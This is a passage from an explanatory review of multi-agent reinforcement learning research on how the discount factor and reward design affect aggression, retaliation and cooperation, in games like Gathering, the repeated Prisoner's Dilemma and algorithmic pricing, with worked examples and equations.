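In Gathering, an apple reappears a fixed number of steps after a player collects it, and a player removed by the beam also stays out for a fixed number of steps. The experimenters varied both numbers and trained agents for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each). They measured aggression as the rate at which agents used the beam while both players were present.

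Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival out for longer. The length of the absence, which Leibo and colleagues call the "conflict-cost", harms only the victim. It is the attacker's *N* in the example, so a longer absence should make attacks more attractive. Scarcity affects *g*, because removing the rival adds nothing to the attacker's harvest if apples reappear faster than one player can collect them. The differences in beam use appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where beam use changed later, it almost always rose.

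Leibo and colleagues then paired peaceful policies, from settings with plentiful apples and short absences, with aggressive ones from the opposite settings, and compared the returns. Most of the social dilemmas they found were Prisoner's Dilemmas. One motive for aggression was greed, since an attacker could have all the apples to itself. The other was fear, since a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never had time alone with the apples, while two aggressive players each had some because they tended to take turns removing each other.

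In Wolfpack, two learning agents play wolves that chase a prey. When one touches it, each wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defection means hunting alone and is measured as two minus the average number of wolves per capture, which is 1 if the wolves always hunt alone and 0 if they always hunt together. A larger team reward or a wider capture radius led to more joint hunting. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Hunting alone does not directly harm the other wolf, so Wolfpack measures a lack of cooperation rather than aggression.

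### Less discounting, more defection

A third experiment varied the agents instead of the games. Social psychologists have proposed that people's concern for future consequences affects how much they cooperate, and the experimenters varied the discount factor as a rough counterpart to that concern. They also varied network size and how much past experience each agent stored and learned from.

| Change to the agents | Attacks in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack | Leibo and colleagues' explanation |
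|---|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | More, unless apples were very abundant | More | In Gathering, the benefit of an attack comes later |
| More stored experience | Fewer | Less | Practice helps evasion more than aiming, and gives wolves more chances to learn joint hunting |
| Larger network | More | Less | Attacking in Gathering and joint hunting in Wolfpack are the harder skills |

The Gathering result fits the investment argument, including the exception where apples were very abundant. In that case, even agents that discounted future rewards only slightly did not learn to attack, because they had nothing to gain from the rival's absence.

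In Wolfpack, agents with higher γ hunted alone more often, which is harder to explain. A wolf that waits beside the prey for its partner gives up a reward now for a larger one later, so a longer horizon ought to favour waiting. If the joint reward were twice the lone reward and the partner ten steps away, waiting would be worth 0.70 lone rewards at γ = 0.9 and 1.81 at γ = 0.99. Leibo and colleagues give the delayed-benefit explanation only for Gathering and offer none for the effect of γ in Wolfpack. Less discounting led to more defection in both games, but probably for different reasons.

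The effect of network size shows that an agent may stay peaceful because it cannot learn to attack, even when attacking would earn more reward. In Gathering, an attacker has to track and hit a moving rival, whereas a peaceful player can mostly ignore its rival. A higher discount factor may also have raised aggression partly by making the advantage of attacking easier to learn. In the apple example, the attack is worth 0.06 apples at γ = 0.95 and 1.05 apples at γ = 0.99, and an agent learning from noisy outcomes would learn the larger advantage much sooner. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a stronger incentive from the effect of one that is easier to learn.

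The beam-use rates are averages over whole episodes, so it is unclear whether agents with a longer horizon attacked earlier or just more often. The paper's text does not state how many training runs each average covers or how much the runs differed. This matters because independent learners can develop different habits from the same starting conditions. A limited search found no replication of the discount result. *SocialJax (2025)*, a recent suite of social dilemmas for learning agents, tests different algorithms and ways of sharing reward.

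### Removing rivals from a commons

Apples in Gathering always grow back, but Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which players can exhaust the supply. An empty site with more than four apples nearby has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple at each step. With one or two apples nearby the chance is 1%, and with none the site stays bare until the episode ends. A single hit with the beam, called tagging in the paper, removes a player from the game for 25 steps. As in Gathering, tagging earns no reward and takes time that the tagger could have spent harvesting.

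Here the benefit of an attack can last much longer than the victim's absence. If a rival thins out a dense patch, each site may take about 100 steps to regrow instead of ten, and if the rival strips the patch, it never regrows. Keeping the rival away protects many later harvests, which should matter more to an agent with a long horizon. The agents had the same default γ of 0.99 as in Gathering.

The groups went through three phases during training. For about the first 900 episodes, apples were plentiful, and agents found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped. They then became such efficient harvesters that they destroyed the supply. At the worst point, all the apples were gone about 500 steps into an episode, and agents collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500, they began tagging each other again, at first only when apples were very scarce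 and later with progressively more apples available. Because the supply shrank during each episode, this change probably made attacks happen earlier, although Perolat and colleagues did not record their timing.

The fighting helped the group because, with some players always out of the game, the apples had time to regrow. Total harvests recovered to slightly above their original level. In runs with the beam disabled, agents often exhausted the supply before the episode ended. So a high attack rate doesn't always mean that agents are sacrificing growth, since in this game the attacks preserved it.

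In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag. It kept the others out of a small territory, maintained a healthy supply of apples there and collected more than they did. When all twelve could tag and walls made territories easy to defend, rewards became more unequal. On a map where one region was more fertile than the rest, the first agent to learn to exclude others kept its lead over its rivals. This resembles the lasting advantage that makes an early attack worthwhile, although the agent gained its lead early in training rather than early in an episode.

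Perolat and colleagues also compared groups with different numbers of taggers. After 3,000 training episodes, a tagging policy earned more than a non-tagging one regardless of how many others tagged, so the only stable outcome was for everyone to tag. However, the average return was highest when seven players did not tag. In a separate comparison, they mixed players with γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9 and plotted the returns of each type. They did not discuss the result or report how often each type fired, so the comparison does not confirm the finding from Gathering.

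Another game in which agents can remove their rivals gives some evidence about when they attack. It comes from *MAgent (2017)*, a platform for games with very large numbers of agents, and lets agents eat food or kill each other to monopolise it. Trained agents rushed to the food first and tried to kill each other only when they came close. One would expect this order if attacking reduces an agent's reward and making a detour to find a victim, without eating on the way, reduces it further.

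An agent's attack rate may depend on the other agents it trains with as well as on its reward. *Melting Pot 2.0 (2022)*, a collection of test games that includes the commons game, needed opponents that were quick to fire. It trained them on the ordinary apple reward, but alongside other agents that received an extra reward for firing, and the opponents became quick to fire too. An experiment on γ would therefore have to hold the training partners' behavior constant.

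### Other models of far-sighted conflict

Economists had described a similar effect of long horizons before these experiments. *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) presents a theoretical model in which rivals waste more on conflict when they care more about the future, when resources can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) explains how war can be rational even when both sides know everything relevant and could share peacefully. If doing better than the opponent today means doing better tomorrow, a side that settles peacefully gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

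In an invented example, two rivals share an income of 1 per period equally, and each spends 0.1 on defence, which leaves each with 0.4. A war destroys one period's income, after which the winner keeps everything forever and needs no defence. With even odds, war is worth 0.5γ/(1−γ) to each side, and peace is worth 0.4/(1−γ), so war is the better choice when γ exceeds 0.8. At γ = 0.5, war is worth 0.5 and peace 0.8, while at γ = 0.9 war is worth 4.5 and peace 4.0. If war is the better choice, starting it immediately is best, because every period of delay yields only 0.4 and postpones an outcome worth 0.5 per period on average. Without the saving on defence, war would never be the better choice, because it would only redistribute the same income after destroying some of it.

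*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) tested a related model in a laboratory experiment. As predicted, open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. This is evidence that the incentive exists, but not that reinforcement learners will discover it.

In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) placed two agents in a small maze and calculated how much future reward each could expect from every position, averaged over many randomly drawn goals. The second agent learned its best responses to the first agent's fixed policies. When the agents could not share a cell, the positions with the highest value for a far-sighted second agent (γ = 0.99) were those from which it could trap the first in a dead-end corridor. The value of trapping appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, although the researchers call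 this observation anecdotal.

They also measured the correlation between how good a position was for one agent and how good it was for the other. For far-sighted agents, the rule against sharing cells changed the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45, so their interests became more opposed. For short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1), it went from −0.54 to −0.45, because both wanted to avoid getting in each other's way. With the rule in place, the two pairs were equally opposed overall. The longer horizon made a new way of restricting the rival valuable without increasing the conflict between the agents.

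### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has varied the payoff of an attack more often than it has varied the horizon. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments (2025)* studied simulated foragers whose behaviour evolved by selection. At full strength, an attack instantly killed any agent in range. With the damage halved, agents attacked much less often, spent more time feeding and formed larger populations. Shorter absences in Gathering have a matching effect, since an attack that removes fewer rivals gains the attacker less for the time it takes. However, selection has no discount factor, so the experiment doesn't test the role of the horizon.

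In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), a large language model wrote a program that each of the ten players in Gathering ran, then revised it three times to raise their average reward. When the feedback was only that average, the model wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted actions. When the feedback also included measures of equality, sustainability and peace, it wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never attacked. The difference in harvest was small. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs collected 4.58 apples per step with only the average as feedback and 4.59 with the added measures.

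Gallego's objective counted every apple in the 1,000-step episode equally, so the horizon covered the whole game, yet peaceful programs still did at least as well as aggressive ones. This is probably because the objective was an average over all players. Taking an apple from a rival doesn't raise that average, and the time spent aiming lowers it. A long horizon makes an attack worthwhile only if the attacker's objective counts its own gain but not the victim's loss.

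*Talk, Judge, Cooperate (2026)* reports the opposite effect in language-model agents. The agents played a repeated donation game, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to benefit another, and could gossip about each other's behaviour. Most models cooperated more as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99, especially those built for reasoning. The agents took γ into account in their written deliberations, so the result concerns how language models reason about a stated horizon rather than what agents learn from discounted rewards. The timing of gains and losses is also reversed. A defector in Gathering gives up reward while aiming and gains later, whereas a defector in the donation game gains immediately by not giving and loses later, when others hear about it.

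## How a longer horizon can restrain aggression

An attack on a rival that can retaliate often brings an immediate gain and a later loss, unlike an attack in Gathering. The threat of retaliation therefore deters only agents that give enough weight to later rewards.

### The retaliation threshold

The standard model is a Prisoner's Dilemma that the same two players repeat without a known last round, where defection stands for an attack. In each round, two cooperators get *R* each and two defectors get *P* each. If only one player defects, the defector gets *T* and the other player gets *S*. The payoffs satisfy *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, for example *T* = 4, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0.

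Suppose that one player follows the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If the other player always cooperates, it receives *R* in every step. If it defects, it receives *T* once and *P* from then on, since its best reply to permanent defection is to defect too. Cooperation is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; T + \frac{\gamma P}{1-\gamma}$$

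Multiplying by 1−γ and rearranging gives the threshold:

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

The threshold is the attacker's gain in the step of the attack divided by the difference between the payoffs for a successful attack and mutual defection. For payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Better choice |
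|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | Defect |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Equal |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 5 | Cooperate |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 13 | Cooperate |
| 0.99 | 100 | 300 | 103 | Cooperate |

An effective horizon of 1.5 steps is enough to restrain aggression here because the punishment starts in the next step and never ends. Milder or slower retaliation requires a longer horizon.

| Retaliation | Threshold for γ | Effective horizon (steps) |
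|---|---|---|
| Immediate and permanent | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Lasts two steps, then cooperation resumes | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| Lasts one step, then cooperation resumes | 0.50 | 2 |
| Permanent, but the victim notices only one attack in ten | 0.83 | 6 |
| Permanent, but starts only after 10 steps of attack | 0.896 | 9.6 |
| Permanent, but starts only after 100 steps of attack | 0.989 | 92 |

The delay before retaliation matters most. If the attacker can collect *T* for *k* steps before the victim retaliates, the condition becomes γ^k ≥ 1/3, so the horizon needed to deter the attack grows almost in proportion to *k*. In a video game where an agent acts several times a second and a counterattack takes a minute to arrive, even γ = 0.99 may be too low for the threat of retaliation to deter an attack.

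### The folk theorem and the need for memory

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. According to the folk theorem, if a game repeats without a known end and the players are patient enough, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, provided that it gives each player a higher average reward than the others could limit it to. In the example, a player can always secure 1 per step by defecting. Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, can therefore be an equilibrium. So can an unequal arrangement in which both players cooperate in 60% of steps and only the second cooperates in the rest, which gives them averages of 3.4 and 1.8.

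The folk theorem describes outcomes that patient players could sustain, but it doesn't predict which one they will reach. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, because a player gains nothing by cooperating with an opponent who always defects. If players know which round is last, they can also defect in it without facing later punishment, which can undermine cooperation in earlier rounds.

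The theorem also requires strategies that depend on what happened before. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs and actions in every step, so a policy without memory is a fixed probability of cooperating. Defecting against such a partner doesn't change how it acts later, so defecting is the best choice even at γ = 0.999. A policy can retaliate in this game only if its input includes past actions. In a game with a map, the current state may include traces of an attack, such as a damaged building or an approaching army, but a policy without memory may not be able to tell who started the fight.

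### Learned reciprocity

In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) let each agent respond to what both agents did in the previous round, which allows sixteen deterministic strategies. They assumed that the two agents take turns learning, each finding its best response while the other's strategy stays fixed, and looked for strategies that are best responses to themselves.

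Three strategies qualified. Constant defection always qualifies, and the grim strategy qualifies above the threshold derived earlier. The third is win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a good payoff (*T* or *R*) and switches after a bad one (*P* or *S*). If one player attacks, both defect in the next step and then return to cooperation. This punishment lasts only one step, so the threshold is higher, at (*T*−*R*)/(*R*−*P*), which is below 1 when *T* + *P* < 2*R*. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action, doesn't qualify in general. After one defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and either would do better to forgive.

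Usui and Ueda then ran Q-learning with payoffs *T* = 6, *R* = 4, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, against a partner that always played win-stay-lose-shift. The threshold for this strategy is γ = 2/3. At γ = 0.9 the learner also adopted win-stay-lose-shift, and at γ = 0.2 it learned to defect constantly. In theory, at γ = 0.9, defecting once from mutual cooperation returns 39.3, while continuing to cooperate returns 40. At γ = 0.2, constant defection returns 6.46, while cooperating for one more step first returns 5.29.

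The discount factor, γ, was the only setting that changed in these agents' training, so the result is direct evidence that a longer horizon can produce restraint. However, the partner already had a strategy that punished attacks, and the simulations don't show that two agents learning simultaneously would develop one.

With a grim partner, the learner unexpectedly cooperated at γ = 0.2, although it was predicted to defect below the threshold of 0.4. A grim partner never cooperates again after a defection, so the learner could defect against a cooperating partner only once per game, which was too rarely to learn how much that defection was worth. When the partner made a mistake in 1% of its actions, cooperation could resume, and the learner defected constantly, as predicted. An irreversible punishment may therefore restrain a learner partly by preventing it from exploring attacks.

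*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a larger group of 10,000 Q-learning agents on a grid, where each played the Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours. Cooperating raised an agent's reputation and defecting lowered it. Lengthening the horizon by raising γ clearly increased cooperation, which survived only where γ was high and agents updated their estimates slowly.

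Zhao and colleagues also trained agents with different discount factors (γ), in a game where defecting raises an agent's payoff by 0.42 per interaction and lowers its partner's by 1.42. Each agent's reward mixed its own payoff with its neighbours' average payoff, which counted for more when the neighbours had better reputations. With these payoffs, cooperating gives an agent a higher immediate reward once its neighbours' average reputation exceeds about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. A longer horizon may therefore have helped agents reach a state where cooperating increased their immediate reward, so retaliation need not explain the result.

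### A horizon stated in a prompt

The donation game in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests the same trade-off in language models. The models received the discount factor in their prompts, not through training, along with an instruction to maximise their own discounted reward. Nine agents played 36 rounds, though the prompt described the game as endless. A donor could pay 1 to give a recipient 5, agents alternated between the two roles, and no pair met twice. Recipients could post public messages about the donors.

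If everyone refuses to help an agent after its first reported defection, cooperating earns it −1, 5, −1, 5 and so on, starting from its turn as donor. With a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, this stream is worth

$$\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Cooperation is worth more than defection when the discount factor γ exceeds *c*/*b*, where *c* is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating and *b* is the payoff the other player gains. In this game, that threshold is 0.2. At γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99, cooperation is worth about −0.5, 2 and 198, compared with 0 for defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 has the same structure. A player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3, so the threshold is 1/3.

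The table shows the share of decisions in which donors cooperated.

| Model | γ = 0.1, with messages | γ = 0.99, with messages | γ = 0.99, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 4% | 69% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 52% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 27% | 94% | 0% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 24% | 94% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 60% | 8% |
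| GPT-4o Mini | 100% | 99% | 36% |

At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat cooperated in 90% of decisions and GPT-4o Mini in all of them. In one example at this setting, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner wrote that cooperating was worth about 2, which matches the formula, and chose to donate.

Without messages, future partners could not know what a donor had done, and six of the eight models never cooperated even at γ = 0.99. So the stated horizon mattered only when others could respond to a defection. GPT-4o Mini cooperated at every discount factor, which suggests a general tendency to help rather than a calculation about the future. The prompts encouraged the models to check whether a single deviation would benefit them, but removing that advice mainly affected weaker models.

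### Pricing algorithms

Economists have studied retaliation between learning algorithms most closely in markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), Q-learning agents setting prices for competing firms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Undercutting a rival to take its customers is the equivalent of an attack, although it benefits the customers.

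In the basic version, two firms chose simultaneously from 15 prices, and each agent saw both firms' previous prices. The discount factor was 0.95. The competitive price, at which neither firm could raise its single-round profit by changing its price alone, was about 1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about 1.92. If firms could choose any price, each would earn about 0.337 per round at the joint maximum and 0.223 at the competitive price, and a firm that undercut the joint maximum could earn up to 0.412 for one round. If undercutting led to competitive prices forever, the retaliation threshold would be about 0.39, so the threat could easily sustain high prices at a discount factor of 0.95.

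Calvano and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned such a threat by forcing one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices gradually returned to their previous level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment followed by renewed cooperation. In later work, they also cited the effect of the discount factor as evidence that the collusion was genuine, since a threat of punishment should deter an agent less if it gives less weight to future rewards.

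In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of agents and questioned this interpretation. They stopped all learning after training and tested the fixed policies.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one agent to undercut for one period | Rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their earlier pattern |
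| Force one agent to raise its price instead | Rival's price still fell in 960 pairs |
| Check whether the one-period undercut paid | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Calculate the best possible deviation against the fixed partner | Raised profit by 17.5% on average |
| Match agents from different training runs | The rise above the competitive price shrank by 80% |

A firm that punishes only undercutting has no reason to respond the same way when its rival raises its price. A rule that punishes any departure from the agreed price might produce the same response to both, but it should also make departures unprofitable. Yet in all but one pair, at least one agent could have earned more by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices persisted because the agents never tried the profitable deviations.

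The audit confirms that the agents learned high prices but weakens the claim that the threat of retaliation sustains them. The effect of the discount factor doesn't establish that claim, because γ also changes how Q-learning updates its estimates and could alter what the agents learn without making the threat more effective. Other researchers have found high prices with algorithms that cannot punish because they do not condition on past prices.

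Whether agents cooperate also depends on how they learn. According to the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), when an ordinary Q-learning agent was paired with a deep Q-network, the faster learner exploited the slower one instead of colluding with it. Both may have had the same reasons to cooperate, but the faster agent found a way to profit before the slower one could respond.

### Why independent learners still defect

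When the discount factor is above the retaliation threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, but two untrained agents may never reach it. Suppose both act at random, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperating earns 1.5 on average and defecting earns 2.5. Because the partner does not yet respond to past actions, the choice does not affect future rewards, so defecting is better by 1 at any discount factor.

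Both agents therefore start to defect more often. Once they defect nearly all the time, an agent that tries cooperating gets 0 instead of 1, and its partner hasn't learned to reward the attempt. One of them would have to keep cooperating until the other learned to reciprocate. An independent learner has no reason to do this because it ignores how its own behaviour can change what the other learns.

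The risk of cooperating also affects which equilibrium the agents reach. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one when a player is unsure what the other will do, over the one that pays most. If each player can choose only between the grim strategy and constant defection, grim is the safer choice when

$$\gamma > 1-\frac{R-P}{T-S}$$

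In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the grim strategy (cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect) can sustain mutual cooperation only if the discount factor γ is at least 1/3. At γ = 0.4, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player should choose grim over constant defection only if it believes its partner will choose grim with a probability above 75%. At γ = 0.9, a probability of about 6% is enough. A longer horizon therefore makes reciprocity less risky, but this calculation assumes that both strategies are already available, whereas untrained agents first have to discover grim.

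In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) found widespread defection despite a long horizon. They placed 32 agents in a network and repeatedly matched them with random neighbours in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network and saw its current opponent's last action. The payoffs were 0.3, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.3, so γ, which was 0.99 throughout, was well above the retaliation threshold of 0.2.

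After 100,000 rounds, every agent defected in most networks where any two agents had more than a 20% chance of being neighbours. Agents cooperated more in sparser networks. Son and colleagues argue that having many neighbours works like a lower discount factor, because an agent is less likely to meet the same strategy again in its next interaction. They also suggest that defection spreads faster where short paths connect the agents. The study didn't test either explanation directly, and it didn't vary the discount factor.

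The discount factor γ alone couldn't guarantee cooperation in this game, because cooperation also depends on how many neighbours retaliate. Defecting gains an agent 0.1 immediately, and meeting a defector instead of a cooperator in the next interaction lowers its reward by 0.5. If a share *s* of its neighbours retaliate for its last action, cooperation is worthwhile only when 0.5γ*s* ≥ 0.1. At γ = 0.99, at least a fifth of the neighbours have to retaliate, and if fewer do, no discount factor makes cooperation worthwhile.

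Letting agents choose their partners made cooperation much more common, because cooperative agents could seek each other out. But when agents could see only an opponent's last action, also revealing the opponent's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of interactions. When they could see the last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation exceeded 50%. Son and colleagues explain that a defector only had to learn to exploit one chosen victim, while a cooperator had to learn to retaliate separately against many attackers. Information about opponents can therefore help an attacker as well as a potential victim.

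### Accounting for the other agent's learning

An agent can escape this trap if its training takes into account how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced such a method, LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). An independent learner adjusts its policy to increase its return against the opponent's current policy, whereas a LOLA agent uses the policy expected after the opponent's next learning step.

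Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two policies, *V*₁ and *V*₂ the agents' returns, and η the size of the opponent's learning step. LOLA tries to increase

$$V_1\!\left(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial\theta_2}\right)$$

For small steps, this adds the following term to the direction in which agent 1 changes its policy:

$$\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial\theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial\theta_1\partial\theta_2}$$

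The first derivative measures how much agent 1 benefits from a change in agent 2's policy. The second measures how agent 1 can alter agent 2's incentive to make that change.

In a small example, agent 2 cooperates with probability *x*. One step later, agent 1 returns the favour with probability *r* if agent 2 cooperated, and otherwise defects. Cooperation costs 1 and gives the other agent 3, as before. Leaving out constant payoffs, the returns from this exchange are

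$$V_1=3x-\gamma r x,\qquad V_2=-x+3\gamma r x$$

Returning favours lowers agent 1's payoff by γ*x* for each unit of *r*, so an independent learner reduces *r*. But when 3γ*r* exceeds 1, agent 2 gains by cooperating more. At γ = 0.9, this requires *r* above 0.37.

Suppose that *x* = 0.1, *r* = 0 and η = 0.1. The ordinary incentive to change *r* is −0.09, and LOLA's extra term is 0.1 × 3 × 2.7 = 0.81. The total is +0.72, so a LOLA agent becomes more willing to return favours, and agent 2 eventually has a reason to cooperate. This still depends on the horizon, because at γ = 0.3 cooperation would not be worthwhile for agent 2 even if the LOLA agent returned every favour.

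In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by playing much like tit-for-tat, while independent learners mostly defected. The original LOLA method calculates the opponent's learning step from the opponent's return and policy, or from estimates of them based on the opponent's behaviour. Son and colleagues note that methods that model opponents or use their internal information can become impractical as the number of agents grows.

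*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu and colleagues, 2022) treats a sequence of games, during which the opponent keeps learning, as one long game. It rewards the agent for the whole sequence, so the agent's horizon extends across the opponent's training, and it avoids calculating the opponent's learning step. Agents using the method cooperated with each other but learned to exploit ordinary learners. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the approach by making actions more likely when they benefit the other agent and past interaction with that agent has gone well. In several social dilemmas, it produced cooperation that was hard to exploit.

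An agent that is aware of its opponent's learning can teach the opponent that attacks have consequences. But it can also teach the opponent to accept an unequal arrangement, which the folk theorem allows, so this awareness alone does not make an agent peaceful.

### When the effect of the horizon reverses

The retaliation model and the investment model from Gathering differ mainly in when an attack pays. Suppose that peace earns an agent *R* per step. An attack earns *A* in its first step and an average of *L* per step afterwards. Attacking is the better choice when

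$$(1-\gamma)A+\gamma L>R$$

Raising γ moves weight from *A* to *L*. A longer horizon therefore discourages an attack that brings gains first and losses later, and encourages one that brings them in the reverse order. When both *A* and *L* exceed *R*, attacking yields more reward than not attacking at any horizon, and when both are below *R*, it always yields less.

*L* depends largely on whether the victim can retaliate. Peace earns 3 per step, as in the earlier example. After an attack, the attacker earns 5 per step if it permanently removed the victim and 1 per step if the victim survives and retaliates. The table compares an attack that earns 4 immediately with one that earns 2 because the attacker has to spend time preparing it.

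| Chance of removing the victim | Average later payoff (*L*) | Attack that earns 4 at first pays | Attack that earns 2 at first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | If γ is below 1/3 | Never |
| 25% | 2 | If γ is below 1/2 | Never |
| 50% | 3 | At any γ below 1 | Never |
| 75% | 4 | At any γ | If γ is above 1/2 |
| 100% | 5 | At any γ | If γ is above 1/3 |

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to an attack that earns 4 and cannot remove the victim. Gathering is closer to the opposite corner of the table, since aiming takes time and a hit temporarily removes the victim. A victim that survives but has no memory doesn't deter attacks either. If it keeps cooperating, the attacker keeps earning 4 per step, which is better than peace at any horizon.

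The chance of removing a rival can also change during an episode. Suppose that it starts at 100% and falls by one percentage point per step as the rival builds defences. If an attack earns 2 at first, an agent with γ = 0.5 has a reason to attack only during the first 25 steps, while an agent with γ = 0.9 has one during the first 48. The attack is worth most at the start for both agents. The agent with the longer horizon gains more from it, but would leave the rival alone once the rival could defend itself.

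## Rewards for events during the game

Lengthening the horizon gives a distant win more weight. Designers can also keep the horizon as it is and reward the agent sooner, for events on the way to a win, such as killing a unit, damaging a building or taking ground. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for a win 1,000 steps ahead has a discounted value of 0.00004. A bonus of 0.1 for an enemy unit that dies ten steps after the order to attack has a discounted value of 0.09 when the order is given, about 2,000 times as much.

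Event rewards also change what an agent learns first. Suppose an untrained agent playing at random kills an enemy unit in one episode out of ten and wins one out of ten thousand. It then has a thousand episodes with a kill for every win, so it learns to fight long before it can learn whether fighting helps it win.

The form of the reward also affects strategy. If the agent earns reward for damage and the enemy can repair its buildings, the agent can collect reward for damaging the same building repeatedly. The agent usually receives a reward for territory at every step. At 0.001 per step for each tile, a tile held from step 200 to step 1,000 brings 0.8 and one held from step 800 brings only 0.2, which favours early expansion. But an agent that holds 50 tiles earns as much from 20 more steps of play as from a win worth 1, so it also has a reason to delay the final attack.

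### How a bonus can make a losing attack the best policy

In an invented strategy game, a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss −1, with no discounting. An early attack wins 30% of games, and on average it destroys 12 enemy units and loses 15 of its own. A build-up wins 65% of games. On average it destroys only 4 units and loses 3, because it usually settles the game in one short battle.

| Reward | Value of the early attack | Value of the build-up | Better strategy |
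|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | −0.40 | 0.30 | Build-up |
| Result, plus 0.05 per enemy unit destroyed | 0.20 | 0.50 | Build-up |
| Result, plus 0.1 per enemy unit destroyed | 0.80 | 0.70 | Early attack |
| Result, plus 0.1 per enemy unit destroyed, minus 0.1 per own unit lost | −0.70 | 0.40 | Build-up |

With a bonus of 0.1 per destroyed unit and no penalty for losses, the best policy is an attack that loses 70% of its games. The attack becomes better than the build-up when the bonus exceeds 0.0875, which is the difference in their values without the bonus (0.7) divided by the eight extra units that the attack destroys. Discounting lowers this threshold. If the attack's games end at step 200 and the build-up's at step 1,000, with all the fighting at the end, a bonus of 0.041 is enough at γ = 0.998. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives a similar example from chess, where an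 agent that earns a point for each captured piece may learn to capture as many as possible and still lose the game.

Penalizing lost units solves the problem in this example but not in general. Under the last rule in the table, a raid that destroys 15 units, loses 5 and wins 30% of games would earn an average reward of 0.6, more than the build-up's 0.4.

The penalty also helps in self-play. Without it, if two copies of an agent each destroy ten of the other's units, both gain 1 from the bonuses, so the game is no longer zero-sum and both players gain from constant fighting. The penalty cancels these gains, as OpenAI's reward scheme for Dota 2 did.

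### Shaping that preserves the best policy

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add rewards for intermediate progress without changing which policies are optimal. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a score. For each move from a state *s* to the next state *s′*, the agent receives the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. If the potential measures damage to an enemy building, for example, the agent loses the reward it earned for the damage when the enemy repairs the building.

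Over an episode of *T* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

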